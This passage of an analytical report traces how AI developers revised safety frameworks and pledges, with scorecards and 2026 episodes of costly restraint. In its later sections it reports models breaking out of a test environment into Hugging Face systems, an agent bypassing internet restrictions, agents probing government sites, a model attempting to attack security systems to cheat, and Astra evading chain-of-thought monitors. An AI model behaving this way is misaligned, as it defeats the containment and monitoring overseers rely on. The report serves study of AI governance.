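Many critics objected less to the new policy than to how Anthropic had presented the old one. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, one person recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said the change broke "a meaningful promise" that people had relied on when they chose their careers. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it would pause regardless of what its rivals did. But he asked who had promised what, and pointed out that METR had proposed escape clauses from the start.

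METR's proposed clause would have been harder to use than version 3.0. A company that invoked it would have had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can continue without declaring this, although it must admit in a Risk Report if it thinks its models pose significant risks.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz summarised the change as permission to release potentially unsafe models if someone else did so first. He reported that some people now thought companies' safety commitments were worthless.

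Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first but later viewed the change more favourably. They disliked losing the pause commitment because a pause would have been a credible warning that could have moved governments to act, whereas a report admitting high risk would attract much less attention. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They valued the Risk Reports, especially those on models used internally, and stressed that Anthropic had weakened only its promises about future safeguards, not any safeguard already in place.

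They also thought that Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as a minimum number of staff to work on the goals in its Roadmap. They worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports, and that Anthropic would still judge most of its own work.

Legislation did not prevent the change. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's Senate Bill 53. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that this document defines levels of risk but does not tie binding safeguards to them. The legal duty to follow a published framework therefore applies to the thinner document, and Anthropic remained free to rewrite the more detailed one. European rules may preserve more of the original idea. Another commenter on Karnofsky's post noted that companies that sign the EU's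 code of practice agree to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable.

### After the pause commitment

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, and its policy page still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December. Most of the changes concerned oversight. The Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic also promised to disclose when it removes information from the public version of a report. But it narrowed access to the complete reports from all staff with regular clearance to a minimum of 200 employees, citing the sensitivity of the information.

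Anthropic has met some of its new goals. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) followed an initial one in February. In October it completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months before its deadline, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The system had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. The Roadmap of 19 October added a plan to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported. Anthropic chose these goals because it thought it could reach them, so meeting them does not test whether it would accept a large loss.

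The threshold for automated AI research proved hardest to define. Version 3.4 gives two ways to meet it. The first is that Anthropic's models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress becomes twice as fast, plausibly because of automation, with further acceleration likely. For example, if developers normally triple their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, the combined gain is ninefold. At twice the pace, they would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In July Anthropic specified that the threshold is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress does not accelerate.

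On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amendment to its stock market prospectus that it had met this threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the day before, Anthropic had stated, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, since the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's research.

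This announcement is good evidence for Karnofsky's claim about incentives, and equally good evidence for the critics. Anthropic declared that it had reached a major threshold before any released model clearly had, and it would have had strong reasons not to do so if the declaration had led to a pause. But it had also dropped its pause commitment less than nine months before announcing a finding that might have required a pause under the old policy.

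### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, graded each model's risk from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI said it would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that risk was high or lower.

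The April 2025 version kept only the two upper levels, High and Critical. It added self-improving AI as a separate area and introduced reports on how well safeguards work, but it removed persuasion. Fortune (2025) described the removal as a move from mandatory to voluntary testing for models' ability to spread disinformation. The rule on halting development also changed slightly. Before work could continue, the 2023 version required safeguards to have reduced the risk below critical, whereas the 2025 version required OpenAI to have specified what the safeguards would be.

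OpenAI also added a clause saying it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the situation has changed. It must also announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

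This clause is harder to trigger than the one Anthropic adopted in 2024, because it applies only after a rival has released something. That makes OpenAI less likely to end cooperation over a false suspicion, which is the danger in Green and Porter's model, but it also gives a rival that cheats in secret longer to profit.

The condition on overall risk is less strict than it sounds, because once a rival has released a dangerous model, a second one may add little to the total danger. OpenAI decides how large an increase is meaningful, so it may be tempted to judge its own model's contribution too small to count. Williams and Freund saw the same temptation in Anthropic's old clause.

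According to The Decoder, OpenAI made these changes soon after reports that it had considerably shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The timing is suggestive, but automating some tests, as the new framework allowed, can also make testing faster. OpenAI rewrote the framework again in 2026.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In February 2025 it added recommended levels of security for each threshold and a way to deal with AI that deliberately deceives its developers. The same version described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that Google DeepMind's own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. Anthropic made a similar division between its own plans and industry recommendations a year later. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its framework to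 cover models that could manipulate people's beliefs on a large scale and models that might resist human control.

Between October 2024 and April 2025, all three of these leading developers made some of their safeguards depend on what rivals did. American politics shifted against regulation during these six months, and Chinese developers began to catch up. But Anthropic's change came before the presidential election, so the new administration cannot have caused it. Copying is another possible explanation, since the companies read each other's policies.

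Meta achieved a similar result without a competitor clause. In its February 2025 framework, it promised to stop developing any model that reached its critical level. But a model reaches that level only if it would make possible a catastrophic attack that people could not carry out without it. If a rival's model already offers the same help, Meta's model does not reach the critical level.

xAI, the developer of Grok, started with much less and then promised more. Its draft of February 2025 consisted largely of placeholders. The fuller version came out in August, six months after the deadline that xAI had accepted in Seoul. It contained an unusually precise limit, which barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company argued that the limit did not apply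 to a model designed for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just within the limit.

### The retreat from bans on military use

Companies changed their limits on military use separately from their safety frameworks, and earlier. In January 2024 OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policies, but still prohibited using its models to develop weapons. In June 2024 Anthropic began making exceptions for selected government agencies, for example to let them analyse foreign intelligence, while keeping its bans on designing weapons and on domestic surveillance. In November 2024 Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors, although its terms contained a general ban on military use. In February 2025 Google removed its 2018 promise, made after employee protests, not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance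 that violates international norms.

By July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies relaxed rules that displeased a rich and powerful customer, as resource dependence theory predicts. Each change also made refusing riskier for the remaining companies, since the Pentagon could go elsewhere. But some executives may simply have changed their minds. Google's leaders argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help them protect national security.

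According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy*, version 3.0 coincided with a February 2026 meeting at which the Defense Secretary reportedly told Amodei to relax limits on military use or risk losing the Pentagon contract. The meeting is unlikely to have caused the rewrite, because Karnofsky had been working on the new version for about a year and it contained no concession on military use. Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's demand. It gave up the promise that would have slowed its research and kept the ones that restricted a customer, although keeping those had the more immediate cost.

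### Which promises weakened

| Promise | Early wording | Later wording | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards are not ready | 2023: pause, except in an extreme emergency | July 2026: delay only with a clear lead or if all close rivals have strong safeguards | Weaker |
| Anthropic: ASL-3 protections | 2023: required for models above a threshold | July 2026: maintained or improved whatever rivals do | Kept, with less protection against insiders |
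| Anthropic: protection against theft by states | Implied for higher levels, never fully defined | 2026: recommended to the industry | Weaker |
| Anthropic: public assessment of risk | 2024: reports on abilities and safeguards | 2026: regular Risk Reports, with outside review in some cases | Stronger |
| OpenAI: halt at the critical level | 2023: until safeguards reduce the risk | April 2025: until OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards | Slightly weaker |
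| OpenAI: persuasion | 2023: one of four areas of risk | April 2025: outside the framework | Dropped |
| OpenAI: safeguards when rivals have none | 2023: no competitor clause | April 2025: may adjust, under four conditions | More conditional |
| Google DeepMind: safeguards at its thresholds | 2024: the company's own plan | 2025: some depend on others, but more risks covered | Mixed |
| Meta: stop at the critical level | February 2025: only for dangers unique to its model | No later version compared | Conditional from the start |
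| xAI: limits on release | February 2025: mostly placeholders | August 2025: numerical limit on dishonesty | Stronger |
| OpenAI: military use | Until January 2024: banned | Afterwards: allowed, with limits on weapons | Weaker |
| Google: weapons and surveillance | 2018: promise not to build them | February 2025: promise removed | Dropped |

Promises that could stop a company from building or selling a model mostly became weaker or more conditional, while promises to publish information became stronger. This agrees with the predictions that expensive promises made alone will not last and that visible procedures will outlast them. The main exception is Anthropic's ASL-3 protection, which costs money and annoys some customers. The company had already built it into its products, so the prediction about inertia covers it.

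### Erosion or correction

The evidence is mixed on the proposed test for telling learning from drift. Anthropic cited new safety information, including ambiguous results from biological tests and experience with security. But learning should have led it to refine its thresholds or make them stricter. Instead, it removed one threshold and made its most demanding promise conditional, and it named competition as a reason. Hermle and Leicht, whom Gallagher quotes, had predicted in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient".

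The two readings overlap more than their supporters suggest. Keeping the promise would have put Anthropic at too great a disadvantage because its rivals had not made the same one, so competition weakened the promise even if the company's motives were honest. Karnofsky's reasons explain why Anthropic made the change openly and before a crisis, and they give some reason to believe its other promises. But whatever its motive, Anthropic removed the pause commitment from its written promises.

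It is harder to say how much practical protection disappeared with it. Karnofsky believed that no leading company would pause for long on its own because of such a policy. If he is right, the old wording promised something that would never have happened. A company and its critics can also interpret the same sentence differently. When OpenAI released its first model rated High in cybersecurity, it argued that its framework's wording on safeguards against misaligned AI was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards did not yet apply. Gallagher reports that two outside analysts found the wording clear, but nobody outside the company had the authority to decide which interpretation was correct.

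A company can also do more than its policy requires. Anthropic noted in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought best. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, again rejected a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". In the same essay, he announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company had deleted its promise to take this kind of step nine months earlier.

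## Scorecards of whether companies did what they pledged

Several groups have scored AI companies on whether they do what they promised, relying mostly on what the companies publish about themselves.

### The White House pledges

Wang and colleagues scored each of the 16 companies that signed the White House pledges on 30 yes-or-no questions, with two to seven questions per pledge. For the pledge to look for weaknesses before release, for example, they asked whether the company tested its models itself, whether outsiders tested them, and whether the tests covered every danger on the White House's list.

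A company got a point only if material it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the phrase described. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 363 (76%). If they had scored at random, with the same overall share of points, they would have agreed on about half. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the pledges. They settled the disputed scores by discussion.

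The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple, the most recent company to sign, had the lowest score at 13.3%.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring, so lack of time probably does not explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledges were closer to what the first group was already doing. Inflection is an exception, since it signed in July but scored only 36.7%. The other six early signatories were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on meeting such pledges. The scores therefore cannot separate the effect of signing early from the effect of belonging to the association or being a leading developer.

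| Pledge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labels for AI-generated content | 92% |
| Public reports on models | 64% |
| Research on social risks | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Testing for weaknesses | 35% |
| Using AI against society's problems | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The top score, for labelling, is partly an artefact because half of the companies made no models that produce images or sound and so got the points automatically. The other eight still averaged 83.9%. The paper gives two figures for model weights, depending on whether Palantir gets no points or full points.

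The averages also don't show how much results varied within a single pledge. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which also helps sell the models, but only five reported the results of safety evaluations. Seven showed that they tested their own models and eight showed that outsiders tested them, but only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every danger on the list. They were also the only companies with agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, direct access to their models.

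### What public evidence misses

Only the pledge on public reports required companies to publish anything. On the other seven, a company that did the work but didn't disclose it got no points. This matters most for model weights, because a detailed description of the defences could help a thief. The low score for weight security is therefore poor evidence that companies protected their weights badly. Companies may also have no right to publish what they shared with a government or a rival, and the researchers may have missed documents that were removed from company websites or were hard to find there.

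Secrecy is less likely to explain the low score on the pledge to reward people for reporting flaws, because a reward only works if outsiders know about it. Eight companies got no points for this pledge, and most of them had probably done little to keep it.

Public evidence can also make companies look better than they are. Wang and colleagues relied on the companies' own accounts and gave credit for a good step even if the company also did something that undermined it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Some companies judged themselves even more generously. Salesforce, for example, counted a scheme that rewards people for reporting flaws, without saying that it covered AI systems.

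A survey by *MIT Technology Review* suggests that the study did not miss much. In 2024 the magazine asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, its findings largely agreed with theirs, showing more progress on testing and labelling than on sharing information or rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws.

### Who published a framework after Seoul

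The main Seoul pledge is easier to check because signatories had to publish a safety framework by a fixed date, before the AI summit in Paris on 10–11 February 2025. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), only four companies had one five months before the deadline: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the coding start-up Magic.

Shortly after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, reported that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not met every part of the pledge. Among the ten, Meta had published a framework and xAI a draft, but The Midas Project judged both incomplete. It gave six companies an F and Anthropic the highest grade, a B−.

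By December 2025, ten of the original sixteen had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had not, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document covered on-device AI. Of four companies that signed later, Magic and Nvidia had published frameworks, while 01.AI and MiniMax had not.

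Eight of the twenty signatories had therefore missed the deadline by at least ten months. They included all three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out. Chinese companies have other safety obligations. Their government requires security assessments before some AI services launch, and 17 Chinese developers made a separate set of voluntary commitments in 2024, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025). But the three signatories had also promised a framework in Seoul, and the other five companies that missed the deadline were not Chinese. In June 2026, Mistral and Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, still had no framework.

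A company may publish a framework and not follow it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed all twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria and gave them low scores. They found much of the wording too vague to predict what a company would do or to check later whether it had done what it pledged. Counting frameworks also misses changes in their content. Anthropic, for example, counts as having published one both before and after it dropped its pause commitment.

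### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute grades companies' safety practices, including many that no company has pledged to follow. For the July 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, it collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. Most of the evidence was public, but the institute also sent each company a survey, which five answered.

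Seven outside experts then graded the companies on a scale from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). Each expert graded only the areas they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six area grades.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score in July 2026 | Seoul pledge to publish a framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
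| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Published |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Published |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Published |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Published |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | Not published |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | Never signed |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | Published late |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | Never signed |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | Not published |

The letter grades make some small differences look large. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and the institute's report gives the company a C in one place and a C+ in another. xAI missed a D− by 0.05 points.

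The institute also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The published policies support the institute's finding most clearly in Anthropic's case.

The grades are averaged expert judgments. The institute campaigns for stricter rules on AI, so it is not a neutral party, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe. A company could do badly on both even if it kept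 all its promises.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. This may account for part of Mistral's low grade, but not for its failure to publish the framework it had promised in Seoul.

The institute could not verify what companies told it, and it did not grade how well they protect their model weights because they disclose so little. So neither the index nor the White House study can test whether AI companies keep security promises better than promises to prevent misuse, as the chemical industry's record suggested they would.

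### A trend, or only differences between companies?

The institute graded eight companies in both December 2025 and July 2026. Four companies' grades fell, three stayed the same and one, Meta's, rose. Competition intensified over these months, so the grades could be read as evidence that competition lowers standards.

The grades are weak evidence. OpenAI's grade may have fallen by only a few hundredths of a point. xAI answered the previous survey but not this one, so the reviewers had less information about it. The institute also added a reviewer and two indicators, on serious incidents and on military use. Reviewers may have judged the same behavior more strictly as the models became more dangerous. The technology and the government's demands were also changing, so the grades cannot isolate the effect of competition. The White House study scored the companies only once, so it cannot show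 whether their behavior changed.

The differences between companies are much larger than most of the changes over time. Anthropic scored 2.33 points more than Mistral, while three of the five companies whose grades changed moved by a single step, such as from D to D+. The three highest-scoring companies compete directly with each other at the front of the industry. Strong competition therefore does not by itself put a company at the bottom of the table, though these three also have more money to spend on safety and face more public scrutiny than most.

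An overall grade can also stay the same when a company gives up a major promise. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment between the two editions and kept its C+. Its safety framework received the highest grade of the nine companies, because the reviewers valued its detail and its provisions for outside review. The dated policy texts are therefore better evidence of a trend than the grades are.

### Paperwork and substance

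Organization theory predicted that companies would keep up visible procedures longer than expensive substantive measures. The three leading companies got their best grades for information sharing (a B+ for Anthropic and a B− for OpenAI and Google DeepMind). Their worst grades, a D+ or a D, were for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI that may exceed human abilities. In the White House study, public reporting also scored well above average.

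The leading developers run many tests of dangerous abilities, but they rarely use the most demanding methods. According to the Future of Life Institute, none of the nine developers had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review. Such a trial is a controlled experiment that measures how much a model helps people cause harm. Almost none had an independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after many employees had been using the model for some time.

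The panel also found gaps between companies' policies and their conduct. It considered Meta's written whistleblower policy reasonable but criticised the company for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from disparaging it. Reviewers noted similar gaps at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba.

These results agree with the prediction, but the method makes them likely, because researchers who score companies on published documents will naturally find that companies are best at publishing documents. High cost also cannot be the only reason that companies break promises. Writing a framework costs little compared with delaying a launch, yet eight of the twenty Seoul signatories did not produce one. Some may have seen no penalty for ignoring this promise.

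## What companies did when a promise was costly

Evidence on whether AI companies keep costly promises comes almost entirely from 2026 and from two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Six times that year, one or the other refused a customer, restricted a model or delayed its training.

A company may take a costly safety action because it promised to, or because it has just had an accident, politicians are watching or its researchers might leave. For an episode to be strong evidence that a commitment held, the written promise must have required the action, and the company must have had no other good reason to take it.

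### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. In response, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately.

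The contract at stake was worth up to $200 million, about 0.02% of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation three months later. The designation was a much larger threat, because it could force military contractors to stop using Anthropic's models in their defence work. Many of those contractors are also large commercial customers.

Anthropic sued, and on 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that officials had probably retaliated against the company for its public stance. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. These preliminary rulings left Anthropic able to work with other agencies but shut out of Pentagon contracts.

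Of the six episodes, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest case of a company keeping a written promise under pressure. Anthropic had set its limits before the dispute. The Pentagon told the company what would happen if it kept them, and Anthropic accepted the consequences. Resource dependence theory would predict the opposite, since no company can find a substitute for the American government. But Anthropic depended even more on investors and private customers, and most of them stayed.

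Other motives probably helped. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons by themselves, an objection an engineer might raise even if the company had promised nothing. Its employees had joined a company known for caution, and the dispute brought it favourable publicity and many new users. In February, however, the threat was explicit, and Anthropic could not count on that publicity. Anthropic could also challenge a punishment in court, which gave it less reason to give in.

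### The restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations, through a program called Project Glasswing. Many of these organisations maintain widely used software, and with early access they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

No specific written promise required this. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in force since February, no longer mentioned hacking, so there was no cyber threshold for Mythos to cross. The episode therefore shows that a company can be cautious without a commitment, but it doesn't show that a commitment held.

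The restriction kept Anthropic from selling its best model to the general public for about two months. In June the company released Fable 5, the version with added safeguards, to everyone. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

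Anthropic also had commercial reasons to limit Mythos's release at first. A large model is expensive to run, and a company short of computing power may prefer a few big customers to millions of small ones. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell widely also advertises how good it is. And if criminals had used Mythos to attack hospitals or banks, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and a political backlash. These reasons would have favoured a limited release even if Anthropic had never published a safety policy.

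### What OpenAI had to do at the Critical threshold

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI still had a cyber threshold with a pause commitment attached. Its April 2025 framework contained two separate duties for a model at the Critical level:

- OpenAI had to halt further development until it had "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.
- It also had to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm while it developed the model, even if it never planned to release it. Harm counted as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if the economic damage ran to hundreds of billions of dollars.

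OpenAI had not written its standard for the Critical level. The framework's appendix listed security controls only for High, and the company expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. The framework also did not specify how sure anyone had to be that the safeguards would work. For this reason, one critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

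The company's chief executive, or someone the chief executive chose, made the final decisions, although the board could reverse them.

### What OpenAI paused, and when

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After an incident in July | Paused certain training of its latest models, including some of Astra's, for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security requirements |
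| 18 August | Announced that its largest planned training run remained on hold and that it would revise its framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Declared that Astra had reached Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

The two-week pause followed a security incident in July and did not result from the threshold. OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. Astra was not involved. OpenAI then stopped certain reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, while it secured its research systems. It dated the pause from the July incident, not from its later finding about Astra.

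The finding on 7 August had a narrower effect. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing only those internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that some Astra training and testing met the new requirements and continued, while a significant number of other workloads remained paused.

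OpenAI restarted its large run three weeks after the first warning about Astra but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. It released the model six days later, 27 days after the warning.

### Whether OpenAI kept its rule

Read strictly, the commitment to "halt further development" required OpenAI to stop all work on Astra as soon as it suspected that the model was Critical, and to resume only once it had a finished Critical standard. In practice, OpenAI never stopped all work and paused only what did not meet the new requirements.

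OpenAI's conduct can also be read more leniently, because the duty to halt applied to models that had reached Critical, and OpenAI did not decide that Astra had done so until 1 September. By then it had specified new controls, so the condition for ending a halt was already met. The framework also required extra safeguards for models that OpenAI only expected to reach Critical, and the company paused the work that lacked them.

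The lenient reading fits the wording better, but on that reading the wording required little. OpenAI wrote the missing standard, applied it and judged the results sufficient within four weeks, while it had a finished product ready to release. A standard written in advance would have been much harder to fit to the model.

OpenAI had also softened the rule before it began to constrain the company. In April 2025, it dropped the requirement that safeguards bring a model's risk below critical before work could continue. Nobody can tell whether Astra would have passed the old test, because OpenAI no longer grades models that way.

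During the episode, on 18 August, OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the framework again because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's own announcement promised to "evolve" the document to cover training and release together. But when OpenAI declared Astra Critical two weeks later, its announcement still linked to the April 2025 framework. The company therefore released its first Critical model under the old text, although it had expected to finish the update first.

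OpenAI had already loosened the rule. To release Astra, it kept the rule but interpreted it leniently, and supplied the missing details as it went along. The new details were demanding in some respects, and included isolated computing environments, encryption of saved versions of the model, and monitoring of every task in which Astra used tools. Models also had to pass behavioural tests before employees could use them.

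On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages: containing models during research, testing and monitoring them during internal use, and protecting against misuse after release. This addresses a gap in the older approach, which paid most attention to release, but it does not by itself restore a firm rule for when to stop.

### What the Astra pause cost, and what else explains it

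OpenAI said the security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first. This was a sacrifice because OpenAI regarded defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue and a priority for its new chief revenue officer, according to Fortune (2026).

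Other evidence suggests that the slowdown was limited. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August, while the largest run was on hold, OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Many of these experiments may have been small, and AI agents now do much of the setup. But a company that had halted development would not normally set a record for experiments. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) noted that the company also kept working on products for customers.

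OpenAI had several reasons to slow down besides its framework. The July incident had just shown that its research systems were insecure. Members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. Several senior safety staff had left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom thought more researchers would leave if there was no pause.

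OpenAI may also have had a legal reason. California requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. In May, OpenAI (2026) issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to meet California's and the EU's requirements. Openly ignoring the Critical threshold three months later could have attracted regulators' attention.

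OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". This is partly convincing, since the extra controls for Astra followed a test result and Astra had not caused the incident. But OpenAI had already begun tightening its safeguards more generally before that result. The framework most clearly led OpenAI to announce an uncomfortable finding within a day of reaching it and to apply stricter controls to one model. It is much less clear that the framework caused the longer hold on large training runs.

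### Whether Astra was ready

OpenAI had evidence that its safeguards had improved. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, inspired by the July incident, researchers gave models very hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol, with its usual safeguards switched off, tried to do so in 56% of trials, while Astra never did.

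One safeguard had become less reliable, however. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra had more control over this reasoning than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI pointed out that this happened mostly when testers asked, and that Astra broke fewer rules overall.

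Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that finding no failures in its tests did not establish that the model was reliable in every setting. The warning is sensible, but it also shows how much the phrase "sufficiently minimize" left to the company's judgment. A more cautious company could have seen the same results and delayed the release. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, who welcomed the pause, argued that what matters is whether companies take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not whether they delay for a fixed period.

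### OpenAI's September halt

Less than three weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI found a gap in its new controls. On 20 September an AI agent that was supposed to train without internet access got past the restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. It later paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tried to break the system again, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

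The framework did not clearly require this. If OpenAI found evidence that safeguards were not working as expected, it had to check the evidence and review whether the safeguards were sufficient. For a Critical model, though, OpenAI had to have sufficient safeguards during development. It admitted that its safety case, the argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. Once that assumption proved false, the company could hardly claim that it still met the requirement. The September halt is closer to the spirit of the Critical rule than the August slowdown was, because OpenAI stopped nearly everything until it had tested the repair.

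Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after 11 days, evidently counting from the incident. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) dates the decision to halt development to 25 September, so the wider pause probably lasted only about six days.

The timing suggests that public scrutiny also contributed to the wider halt. OpenAI announced it hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites during the summer. Lawmakers were already pressing AI companies to slow down, although Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". For several days OpenAI had stopped only the affected run, and it could have continued that way until the repair was done.

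Customers seem to have barely noticed the halt. On 29 September, while it was in effect, OpenAI updated Astra's system card with a section on "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. OpenAI kept developing its business around Astra while the halt postponed future models.

### Anthropic's training pauses

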